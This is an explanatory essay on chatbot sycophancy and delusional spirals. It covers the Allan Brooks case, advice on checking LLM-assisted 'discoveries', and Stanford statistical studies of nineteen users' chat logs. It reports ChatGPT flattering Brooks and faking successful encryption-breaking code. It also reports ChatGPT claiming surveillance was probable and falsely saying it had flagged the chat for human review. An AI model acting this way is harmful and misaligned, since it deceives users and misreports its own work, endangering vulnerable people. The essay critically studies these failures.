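| 100% | 41% higher |
| 70% | 20% higher |
| 41% | the same |
| 20% | 15% lower |

The pair can do worse than its better member because confidence mixes up how strong an impression was with how reliable that person's impressions are. A partner with poor eyesight may feel just as sure as one with good eyesight, and the pair gives both feelings equal weight. If partners could convey strength and reliability separately, the pair would in theory never do worse than its better member. Bahrami and colleagues found that mismatched pairs failed to beat their better member, as the formula predicts.

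Work on harder questions is less encouraging. In *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) gave general knowledge tests to 105 pairs. Working together raised confidence overall, and talking produced the most accurate answers. But several earlier studies they review found that pairs became more confident without becoming more accurate. The psychologist Asher Koriat found that on questions where more confident people tend to be wrong, pairs still follow the more confident partner and do worse than individuals. The less confident partner also usually gains more confidence than the other loses, so pairs tend to settle above the midpoint of their initial confidence levels.

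### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses "echo chamber" more narrowly than is common, for groups that teach their members to distrust outsiders. In an epistemic bubble, members simply don't hear from outsiders. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He would hear about every development in opera and ballet but might not notice his country sliding into fascism, even though nobody in the network had lied to him or told him whom to ignore.

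Members of an echo chamber may hear outside voices every day, but they don't trust them, because the group's shared beliefs include reasons to think that people who disagree are dishonest or malicious. Nguyen draws on a study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, who found that Limbaugh attacked opposing views and also undermined the integrity of anyone who expressed them. A listener who accepts this has a reason to dismiss criticism before hearing it. Evidence can therefore burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber, since its members have learned to expect hostile criticism.

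A long private chat at first resembles a bubble, because the user's friends and colleagues are absent but have not been discredited. If one of them reads the chat and points out a mistake, the user may well listen. The chat comes to resemble an echo chamber when the chatbot starts to explain away other people's doubts, as when ChatGPT told Shah and Morrin's patient that others might mistake his awakening for psychosis. The comparison is still loose, because Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community that requires agreement from its members, and a chat has only one person in it. Elsewhere, however, Nguyen describes "personal" echo chambers, which someone can build alone and with good intentions. These arise in areas such as ethics and aesthetics, where no empirical test can show whether a supposed expert is one. A user who asks a chatbot whether his awakening is real is in a similar position,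 whereas a user who asks about a proof can have it checked elsewhere.

Nguyen also describes how people can be misled by others who reached their opinions independently. Suppose someone believes in the Paleo diet and chooses advisers because they believe in it too. Their agreement is very weak evidence for the diet, since he would not have chosen them otherwise. The same is true when a user tries several chatbots and keeps the one that agrees with his theory. But agreement can still count as evidence when people rely on someone else's analysis. Nguyen notes that most scientists who accept that the climate is changing have not analysed the data themselves, but they have good reasons to trust the climate specialists who have.

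It is uncertain how many people live in a bubble or an echo chamber. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) reports that systematic reviews find inconsistent and sometimes incomparable results because researchers have defined these terms in many different ways, and sometimes not at all. The Colorado experiment is evidence of what happens in like-minded groups, but it provides little evidence of how often people find themselves in one, because the researchers assembled the groups themselves.

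### When one member writes from what the other has said

A user and a chatbot form a group of two in which the chatbot bases its replies on what the user has said. In Bahrami's experiment, the members of each pair answered before either knew the other's choice, and talked only when they disagreed. Their whole advantage came from those disagreements. A chatbot user usually states the idea first, and a sycophantic reply accepts it, so the disagreement needed for correction may never arise. If it does arise, a chatbot with the overcorrection bias that Dohnány and colleagues describe will drop its objection when the user pushes back. The pair also has no third member who might support the objection, as someone in a group of six might.

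The pool of arguments is also limited for a different reason when a person talks with an AI. A Boulder group lacked the case against its view because its members had not learned it. A large language model has usually learned something of both sides and can often produce a fair case against the user's idea on request, but its replies draw on the arguments that suit what the user has already said.

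Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied this kind of selection using a simple computer program instead of a chatbot. The program drew six numbers between 50 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The program then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three.

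Suppose the six numbers are 130, 110, 150, 70, 50 and 90, which average 100. A participant sees 130 and guesses high. The program then shows 110 and 150, and adds 70 to bring the count to three. The four visible numbers average 115. A careful participant knows that the two hidden numbers must be 50, 70 or 90, counts each as 70, and arrives at 100. Many of Enke's participants averaged only the numbers they could see, although they knew the rule and had answered questions about it. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut this neglect by about half.

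A chatbot user could give himself a similar reminder by asking what the replies have left out. He would still know less about what was missing than Enke's participants, who knew the program's rule and how many numbers it had hidden. He also gets new information less reliably than the people in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, where every intermediary added a reading from a different computer. A chatbot's replies all come from one model working on one growing conversation, and the fortieth may only reword the first. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who reads several copies of the same newspaper and becomes surer of the headline with each one.

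United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, which covers chatbot research from early 2026, compares a sycophantic chatbot to a mirror that returns the user's beliefs slightly amplified. In Nguyen's terms, this is closer to a bubble than an echo chamber, since mirroring the user's beliefs gives him no reason to distrust anyone else. The article suggests asking a chatbot the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion made clear. If the questions are asked in separate conversations, the reply to the neutral one serves roughly the same purpose as the private first answer in Bahrami's experiment. If the two replies differ, the user's opinion has probably influenced the one that agrees with him.

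## Allan Brooks, ChatGPT and a false mathematical discovery

For three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks believed that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics, powerful enough to break the encryption that protects the world's payments. Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, had not finished high school and had no history of mental illness. He later gave his chat history to Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, who reconstructed the episode in the New York Times article *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Over 21 days, he spent 300 hours in the conversation, about 14 hours a day. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT produced more than a million. He doubted the theory, asked for proof, told his friends and wrote to experts, but he kept believing it until he consulted a different chatbot.

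### The first evening

On 6 May, Brooks's eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video of a song about the first 300 digits of pi. Brooks then asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. He had good reason to expect a useful answer. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his later lawsuit against OpenAI, he had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and other work tasks. He also asked it for recipes, for advice during his divorce, and whether his small dog would survive eating a large helping of shepherd's pie. "I always felt like it was right," he told the Times. But anyone can test a recipe by cooking it, so a chatbot's good recipes are little evidence that it can judge new mathematics.

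The conversation moved on to number theory and physics. Brooks remarked that current methods of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, sees this as the turning point. Until then the answers had been "pretty straightforward and accurate", and afterwards they became flattering. OpenAI had withdrawn an unusually sycophantic update only weeks earlier, but its replacement was evidently still sycophantic. ChatGPT could have corrected Brooks by explaining that physicists have treated time as a fourth dimension for more than a century, and it could have done so if asked. But Brooks had offered an opinion rather than a question, and ChatGPT praised it.

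By midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, ChatGPT was calling Brooks's vague idea about time and mathematics "revolutionary". Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had "reshaped everything", including Leonardo da Vinci. The list left out people without degrees whose ideas had turned out to be wrong. To judge it as evidence, Brooks would have had to allow for the cases he could not see, like the participants in Enke's experiment on selected numbers.

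### More than fifty requests for a reality check

The theory was soon named Chronoarithmics, and its central idea was that numbers are not fixed but can "emerge" over time. On the fifth day Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after the British butler his friends joked he would have when he got rich. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of it was real, and it reassured him every time.

Brooks also suspected flattery. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues quote him asking, "You're not just hyping me up, right". Both an honest chatbot that thought well of the theory and a sycophantic one would deny it, so he could not tell from the answer which he had. His suspicion would have helped only if it had led him to ask someone else.

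Each of ChatGPT's fifty reassurances continued a conversation that had become a story about a great discovery, so they were not independent assessments. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever the scene has established. Advice to get some sleep and talk to a friend would not have fitted this scene. Brooks kept asking, which suggests that no answer fully convinced him, but each was enough for him to continue.

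Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the full transcript and measured how agreeable ChatGPT's replies were. He used classifiers, programs that label text automatically, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed to study users' emotional well-being. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, repeats the percentages without mentioning the sample, so they seem to cover the whole conversation, which had more than 5,000 exchanges. There is also no comparison with ordinary chats, where agreement may be common and harmless.

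Still, OpenAI could have used the classifiers to monitor the conversation and intervene without relying on Brooks. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the company had tools that could detect this kind of over-validation but had not connected them to its safety measures. Zeff, however, writes that it is unclear whether OpenAI was running them at the time.

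### Proof, friends and letters

Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs to test the theory, including one meant to crack standard encryption. The first programs were real, but when they made little progress, ChatGPT faked success and reported that the encryption was broken. Brooks could not read the code well enough to notice. Neither the formulas nor the programs persuaded Terence Tao, a mathematician the Times consulted. He said the theory mixed the technical and informal meanings of terms, and that a language model asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat".

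Brooks could have tested the method in a way he understood. A friend could have encrypted a sentence with standard software, kept the key, and challenged Brooks to read it. If the method worked, Brooks could have told the friend the sentence, and the friend would have known at once if ChatGPT had invented an answer. Brooks's own test was set up like an experiment, but only ChatGPT, whose theory was being tested, reported the result.

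His friends did not correct him either. When he sent a screenshot to Louis, his best friend of 20 years, Louis replied, "You might be onto something!" Louis later admitted he had been a little jealous. ChatGPT later wrote business plans that included jobs for Brooks's friends, who were excited but also worried about him. Louis could see that the obsession was unhealthy, but the mathematics he was judging came from ChatGPT, so his encouragement added almost nothing to ChatGPT's own. If Brooks took it as a second opinion, he was counting much the same evidence twice.

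The supposed success with encryption gave Brooks a sense of mission, since he believed anyone else who found the method could bring down the internet. ChatGPT told him to warn people, drafted the messages, and suggested that he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn. He wrote to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, and phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. One person answered, a mathematician at a US federal agency, who offered a useful correction by asking for the proof that Brooks lacked.

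Everyone else's silence was only weak evidence that Brooks was wrong, because experts ignore many messages from strangers. ChatGPT treated it as evidence that he was right, telling him that people were not responding because his findings were so serious. When he wondered whether he had attracted unwelcome attention, it told him that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable". He texted Louis to forget everything and tell nobody, which cut him off from one of the few people who might have talked him out of his belief.

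ChatGPT also had an explanation for open ridicule. It told Brooks that some people "always laugh at the thing that threatens their comfort", according to Gold's CNN report, *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*. Like a member of the echo chambers Nguyen describes, Brooks could now take both mockery and silence as signs of success, so an expert could do little to change his mind short of a detailed refutation.

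### How a second chatbot helped end it

The silence eventually helped because it kept puzzling him. He asked ChatGPT again whether the discovery might be a hallucination, and it answered, "The work is sound." Then he described it to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and explained that language models can generate convincing but false narratives.

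Brooks took this back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long argument. According to Gold, it told him, "I reinforced a narrative that felt airtight because it became a feedback loop." The admission was accurate, but no more independent than the earlier reassurances. A chatbot that gives way under pressure may admit to a mistake it has not made as readily as it endorses a false discovery.

ChatGPT continued to mislead Brooks after its admissions. When he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, it repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew this, but the claims were so insistent that he began to wonder whether the company had added the feature since he left. His expertise and the transcript were not enough to settle the question, so he asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had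 not added the feature. When Brooks contacted OpenAI's support staff himself, he received mostly generic replies, although one eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

Hill and Freedman tested whether Gemini was simply the better model by giving excerpts of the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asking each for the next reply. Wherever they picked up the conversation, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both affirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. Gemini could therefore reject the theory when given all of it in a single message but support it when continuing the existing conversation, so the fresh start seems to have mattered more than the change of model.

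The test was small, and each excerpt contained fewer than 20 messages. The reporters reached the models through developer interfaces rather than the chat products people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of several models, compares the two because researchers almost never test the chat products. With that caveat, the result suggests that a few messages of shared history can be enough to compromise a second opinion.

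Clinicians disagree about whether Brooks was ill. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan read hundreds of pages of the chat and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. Brooks had been sleeping and eating too little and using more cannabis, which can cause psychosis. He denies that cannabis played a part, and the therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan never examined him, and the therapist met him only after he had recovered. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, according to NPR (2026). Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI* reports that he alleges design changes he did not know about had made ChatGPT "ever affirming" and let it draw on memories of earlier conversations.

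### Other supposed breakthroughs

News coverage of Brooks's case helped other people recognise their own delusions. James, a technology worker in New York State, had spent nearly $1,000 on a computer to free ChatGPT, which he believed was sentient, from its makers. He recognised himself halfway through the Times article. Chad Nicholls, a 50-year-old from Ohio with a background in coding, had a similar experience when he saw a television report on Brooks. He describes in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* how he worked for six months on a therapeutic chatbot after ChatGPT told him he had discovered a new way to train AI. Unlike Brooks, Nicholls had real test results, and the program kept failing. But ChatGPT told him the project was real whenever he asked, and he remembers thinking, "Why would the AI lie to me?"

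Nobody knows how common cases like Brooks's are. More than 400 people with similar stories have contacted the founder of the Human Line Project, a support organisation that Brooks helps to run, but people who reject a chatbot's praise have no reason to get in touch. Moore (2026) and other researchers have since looked for patterns in the logs of many users. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, the model Brooks used, but the advice prompted by such cases is not specific to one model.

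### Which checks restore independence

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a post by eggsyntax (2025) on the online forum LessWrong, gives practical advice. It lists warning signs, several of which fit Brooks. They include discussing the idea with a chatbot at length or with its memory switched on, having no peer-reviewed publications in the field, being assured by the chatbot that one is not crazy, and getting no reply from experts. The post then sets out a series of checks.

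A user can test an idea in a fresh session by writing up the idea and its evidence and giving the document to a leading model that has never discussed it, ideally from a new account. Memory must be off because ChatGPT's memory feature, which is on by default, means a new chat is "actually not fresh", as Toner points out. The choice of model matters too, because some are poor judges of delusional ideas even without a shared history. In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the simulated user, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model resisted. Brooks was therefore somewhat lucky that Gemini rejected his idea.

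The suggested prompt refers to "the attached project" and doesn't identify the user as its author. It also mentions that some people have been fooled into thinking they are doing novel research, and asks whether this is such a case. The model then has fewer clues about which answer would please the user. But the first chatbot probably helped write the document, so its influence may remain. If the write-up leaves out a failed test, the new model can't take it into account. Brooks's claims were so extravagant that a summary was enough to expose them, but a more modest false theory in good academic prose might go undetected.

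Users should decide how much weight to give the verdict before they see it. This makes bad news harder to dismiss, but it does not make the verdict more accurate.

The post warns against two responses to a critical verdict that would undo these precautions. The user may show the verdict to the original chatbot, which can explain the criticism away, or argue with the new model until it also agrees with them. Only the new model's first answer is reasonably independent of the user's hopes, and the Times's test suggests that the model could start agreeing within 20 messages.

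Next, the user states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publicly records what it predicts, and runs an experiment that could show it to be false. This step comes closest to a true outside check, provided the user sees the result directly. Recording the prediction first also matters, because people correct a false belief after a failed prediction only if they accept that the failure counts against it. Micky Small, another user in the CBS report, went to a beach to meet a soulmate who ChatGPT had promised would be there. Nobody came, but she went on believing, and about a month later she went to a bookstore for a second meeting. She stopped believing only when nobody came there either.

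The post exempts pure mathematics from this step because theorems are not tested by experiment, but a proof checker can verify their proofs. To use one, Brooks would have had to define exactly what it means for a number to "emerge", and trying to do so might have exposed the problem before he ran the checker.

**Feedback from experts.** Finally, the user publishes a short, modest account with links to the test results and asks for comments. An expert's reply gives the user an independent opinion, but the user learns almost nothing if no expert replies. In that case, the post recommends rewriting the account to be clearer and shorter. This makes experts more likely to read it, but a user could also spend months polishing a false idea without ever hearing why it is wrong.

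### The cost of disbelieving everything

Some readers of the post ridiculed any use of language models in science. In an addendum, eggsyntax answered that researchers already used them to brainstorm, design experiments and outline papers, and that an idea's validity depends on its content, not on how someone arrived at it. The commenter Charlie Steiner objected that the experimental step sets too narrow a standard, since scientists also build instruments, make observations without a prior hypothesis, and find simpler theories that make the same predictions as the old ones. eggsyntax largely conceded this but kept the strict wording, because people who have been fooled would assume that any exception applied to them. The strict wording is reasonable for a short warning, but it will discourage some people whose work is sound.

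To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people believe they have made a breakthrough with a chatbot, and 10 of them are right. Suppose also that a fresh session approves 90% of sound ideas and 5% of false ones, and that an experiment has the same approval rates, with errors independent of the session's.

| | Sound ideas remaining | False ideas remaining | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
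| Before any check | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one fresh session | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| After a second session that repeats the first verdict | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| After one fresh session and the experiment | about 8 | 2 or 3 | 77% |

Approval from a fresh session should therefore make a user more hopeful, but on these numbers the idea is still probably wrong. Running the same model again would not help if it repeated its mistakes. Disbelieving every such claim would be right 99% of the time but would discard all ten sound ideas. Using the session and the experiment together would keep about eight of them.

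## Who sustains the delusion in the chat logs of nineteen people

ChatGPT reassured Brooks more than fifty times, but one transcript cannot show whether he or ChatGPT kept the belief going. He may have sustained it himself while ChatGPT echoed him, or ChatGPT's replies may have revived it whenever he began to doubt. Researchers, most of them at Stanford, tried to distinguish these possibilities using the chat logs of 19 people who had shown signs of delusion while using chatbots. They labelled about 390,000 messages and estimated how well the user's and the chatbot's messages each predicted what either wrote next.

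### The logs and their labels

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs from 19 people. Some uploaded their logs through a survey, and others donated theirs through Brooks's support organisation, the Human Line Project. Nine of the 19 had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light, and nine discussed whether AI was sentient. One tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. Another, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

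The researchers read samples of the messages and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. They could not label every message by hand, so they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply the codes to each one, with the three preceding messages as context. A message counted as endorsing a delusion if its writer apparently believed something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes, fiction and hypothetical remarks did not count.

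To check the labels, the researchers coded 560 items themselves. Gemini agreed with the majority of three human raters on 77.9% of them. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.57 between Gemini and the human majority and 0.61 among the humans, so Gemini was nearly as consistent with the humans as they were with each other. But the humans often disagreed about what a message meant.

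Gemini's delusion labels were less reliable for user messages than for chatbot messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, the second paper from the project, reports that human raters confirmed 67% of the user messages that Gemini had labelled delusional, and that Gemini found 80% of the user messages the raters considered delusional. For chatbot messages the figures were 75% and 82%. Gemini labelled 15.3% of user messages and 28.6% of chatbot messages delusional. If the error rates held throughout the logs, the true shares would be about 13% and 26%. Many individual labels are wrong, but the totals are roughly right because the false alarms and misses partly cancel out.

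On either set of figures, the chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users did. Message length may explain part of the difference, because a long message has more room for a delusional sentence, and ChatGPT wrote more than ten words for every one of Brooks's. Moore and colleagues also found some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, and claims that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance in 37.5%.

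### Four pathways of influence

A count of delusional messages cannot show who was influencing whom. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Ashish Mehta, Moore and their colleagues, estimates this with a statistical model of 390,447 messages. The model uses only the order of the messages, who wrote each one, and whether Gemini had labelled it delusional, not the text itself.

A delusional message can affect later messages in four ways. It can draw a delusional reply from the other party, which the researchers call belief mirroring when the chatbot replies and belief reinforcement when the user does. It can also affect what the same party writes later. A user who has announced a discovery may go on defending it (belief entrenchment), and a chatbot that has praised the discovery may go on praising it (self-consistency maintenance).

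Each pathway has a strength and a half-life. The model measures strength in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a message endorses a delusion. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds, and adding 1 multiplies them by about 2.7. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for a message's influence to fall by half, counting only turns by the party being influenced.

Influence accumulates when a new message arrives before the effect of the last one has faded. Medicines behave in the same way. If the body takes a day to clear half of a tablet, someone who takes one every eight hours has more of the drug in their blood after the fifth tablet than after the first. If the body clears half in ten minutes, each tablet starts almost from zero. The model tracks the accumulated influence z on each pathway with the rule

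z(now) = e^(−λ) × [z(one turn ago) + u]

where u is the number of new delusional messages and λ is the rate of decay. It then multiplies z by the pathway's strength, β, and adds the result to the log-odds. The half-life is 0.69 divided by λ.

### A strong push that fades quickly

A user's delusional message affects the chatbot's next replies with a strength of 5.68 and a half-life of 0.46 turns. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker, at 1.25, but lasts longer, with a half-life of 0.81 turns. Each party's effect on its own later messages lasts much longer still, with a half-life of about two and a half turns.

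The figure of 5.68 is easy to misread because the model applies a full turn of decay before a message has any effect. With so short a half-life, only 22% of the influence remains, so one delusional message from the user adds 1.25 to the log-odds. When nothing delusional has come before, this raises the model's estimate of an average chatbot's chance of endorsing a delusion from 7% to 21%. Adding the full 5.68 would raise it to 96%. In the other direction, one delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%.

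The first, second and last columns of figures below come from *The Dynamics of Delusion*. The other two follow from its rule. The "ceiling", β / (e^λ − 1), is the level that influence approaches if every message on that pathway endorses a delusion.

| Pathway | Strength | Half-life (turns) | Added to the next message | Ceiling | Average in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
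| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 1.09 |

A single delusional message from the user affects the chatbot's next reply more than one of the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages does. Over a run of messages, the chatbot's own have more effect. Three delusional messages in a row from the user, with none from the chatbot, would raise the chance of a delusional reply to 27%, compared with just over 40% for three in a row from the chatbot and none from the user.

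Such runs were common. The chatbot's influence on itself averaged 1.09 log-odds, while the other three influences averaged between 0.24 and 0.39. The chatbot's self-influence multiplied the odds of a delusion by more than seven in about a quarter of its messages, while the user's self-influence did so in fewer than 3% of user messages. When the chatbot's self-influence rose, the researchers could still detect the rise 17 chatbot messages later. They could detect the user's influence on the chatbot for only four.

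The averages depend on both how often each party endorsed a delusion and how much each endorsement counted. Multiplying the share of delusional messages by the ceiling gives roughly the reported average. For the chatbot's self-influence, 28.6% of 4.0 is 1.14. If chatbots had endorsed delusions only as often as users did, their self-influence would have averaged about 0.6, still above the users' 0.39 but much closer to it. So the chatbot's dominance comes partly from its consistency and partly from how often it endorsed delusions.

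Chatbots' average influence on users was 0.38, and users' average influence on chatbots was 0.24. With only 19 participants, the margins of error overlap almost completely, so the results do not establish that chatbots influenced users more than the reverse.

### Unequal partners

The logs suggest that users and the chatbot played different roles. Users tended to cause sudden rises in delusional content, and the chatbot's own earlier messages tended to keep it going. *The Dynamics of Delusion* compares the chatbot to a flywheel, the heavy wheel that keeps an engine turning between strokes. A plausible mechanism is that the model receives all its earlier replies again at every turn. This pattern differs from Dohnány and colleagues' proposal that each party pushes the other further, which suggests that both play much the same role.

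A user's doubt may therefore do little to stop the chatbot's endorsements. Suppose the user and chatbot have both endorsed a theory in every recent message. Under the model, the chance that the chatbot will endorse it again is about 95%. If the user then asks whether any of it is real, that message contains no endorsement, but the chance falls only to about 85% because the chatbot's own endorsements are still in the conversation. These figures describe an average pair in an extreme case, but they fit Brooks's experience.

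Many tests have a simulated user say something delusional and then grade the chatbot's reply. Mehta, Moore and their colleagues argue that tests should also check whether a chatbot can recover after it has already said something wrong. They point out that other researchers are working to make language models more self-consistent, which is useful in most conversations but harmful in delusional ones. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) reports that current chatbots have no good way to slow a conversation that is spiralling.

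A new conversation should remove the chatbot's influence on itself, but the study doesn't test this. Its model assumes it by resetting every influence to zero when a conversation ends. Some participants worked hard to prevent such a reset. Several devised coded messages to check that the chatbot was still "theirs". Another asked the chatbot for a ritual message to preserve its personality, then kept revising the message and pasting it into new conversations, so the user carried the chatbot's earlier text into each one.

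Affection may also have sustained the delusions by keeping people in the chat. Moore and colleagues found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient. The chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within three messages after a user did so. The figures on length are correlations, and someone already attached to a chatbot would probably both write more affectionately and stay longer.

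### Whether the delusion would have grown anyway

These counts don't show whether the chatbot influenced the user or only followed along while the user's delusion developed by itself. To test this, the researchers removed the pathway from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. The reduced model predicted the labels much less well, with a chi-squared statistic of 2,988 on three degrees of freedom, far more than chance could produce. Chatbot messages therefore help to predict what users write next, even after accounting for the users' own earlier messages.

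The statistic is this large mostly because there are so many messages. Including the chatbot's influence raised the probability that the model gave to each user message's actual label by less than 1% on average. That average understates the effect on delusional messages, since most user messages contain no delusion and are easy to predict with or without the chatbot's influence. But the test is much better evidence that the influence exists than that it is large.

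The researchers interpret the result in terms of Granger causality. One series of events Granger-causes another if knowing the first's past helps predict the second better than the second's past alone. For example, a falling barometer Granger-causes storms because it helps predict them better than past weather alone. Low pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm, so the barometer is not a cause in the ordinary sense.

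Several things could be a common cause of delusional messages from both the user and the chatbot. The most obvious is the subject of the conversation. The statistical model lets the tendency towards delusion vary between participants but not between conversations. Someone might use one chat for recipes and another for a cosmic awakening. In the second chat, both parties will produce delusional messages throughout, and the model will attribute some of this to their influence on each other and on themselves. A week without sleep could have a similar effect if it made a user's messages more delusional and also drew stranger replies.

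The labels could also exaggerate the influence, because Gemini read each message together with the three before it. If a chatbot says the user has discovered a new law of physics and the user replies "yes, go on", Gemini may label the reply delusional largely because of what the chatbot wrote. That label is sometimes correct, since agreeing with a delusion is a way of endorsing it. When it is wrong, it makes the user and chatbot look more closely linked than they were. The statistical model assumes every label is accurate, so its margins of error do not account for these mistakes.

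All 19 people had logs that showed delusions, and they or their families believed that a chatbot had harmed them. The sample therefore leaves out people who told a chatbot about a wild idea, heard a sensible objection and dropped it. The logs can show how a delusion continued once it had taken hold, but not how likely a user is to develop one. Most of the chats whose model could be identified were with GPT-4o, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to newer models.

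The model's most important gap for studying mutual error correction is that it includes only endorsements and has no term for a chatbot's objections, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how much a correction would have helped. *The Dynamics of Delusion* notes that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. The obvious experiment, assigning some people to a chatbot that feeds their delusions, would be unethical.

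The chatbot's influence on itself is easier to test, because the test needn't put anyone at risk. A researcher could take a real log, replace the chatbot's endorsements with neutral replies, keep the user's messages unchanged, and see how the next reply changes. The reporters Hill and Freedman took a small step in this direction with their test using excerpts from Brooks's transcript, but they did not vary the earlier replies.

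### What psychiatrists make of the cause

Many psychiatrists have long held that technology supplies the content of delusions without causing them. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that patients often believe the radio or television is talking to them, and that nobody can reasonably blame the device. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, also observe that delusions tend to reflect the themes of their time. Their patient had a psychosis brought on by substance use as well as one involving AI, so we can't tell from this case what the AI contributed.

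Torous can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, because television is a one-way medium. But a chatbot does talk to its user, so a doctor can no longer correct the delusion by explaining how the machine works, he argues. He says the public reports of harm often involve thousands of messages and a belief that the chatbot is sentient, and that speaking to it aloud instead of typing may add to the risk.

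*You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old medical professional who understood language models and had worked with them, though not with chatbots. Badly short of sleep after a long shift on call, she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. Its first replies included warnings that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But after she pressed it to use "magical realism energy", its replies listed traces of him online and described "digital resurrection tools" as emerging. She was in a psychiatric hospital within hours.

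The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and his colleagues, who reported the case, note that she might have become psychotic without a chatbot. She had a mood disorder, took prescription stimulants, had barely slept and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Her relapse three months later supports this, because she was by then using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. But in the logs from before her first admission, the chatbot answered her questions and developed her ideas, which a television cannot do. Pierre and his colleagues conclude that it helped the delusion to form.

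The relapse suggests that she could become deluded again without much encouragement. But a first episode may itself make a second more likely, so the relapse is weaker evidence against the chatbot's role in the first than it may seem. Stephan Taylor, who chairs psychiatry at the University of Michigan, explains in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* that psychosis often begins when a triggering event, such as a strong drug or a bereavement, affects someone with an underlying vulnerability. That account would fit both episodes. If a chatbot can be such a trigger, the illness and the chatbot could both have contributed to the delusion.

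### First episodes at Vanderbilt

Single cases cannot show which patients are most affected, so Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center looked for a pattern in the center's records. They published their study in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 215,712 patients received mental health care at the center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 of them, or 0.013%. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using it, which makes them a useful comparison group.

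Of the 28 patients whose psychosis involved chatbot use, 17 (61%) were in their first episode, compared with 8 (29%) of those who only had delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to the early stage of psychosis, when symptoms are confusing and people are "hungry for answers". A chatbot will supply answers at any hour, possibly before a doctor or relative knows that anything is wrong.

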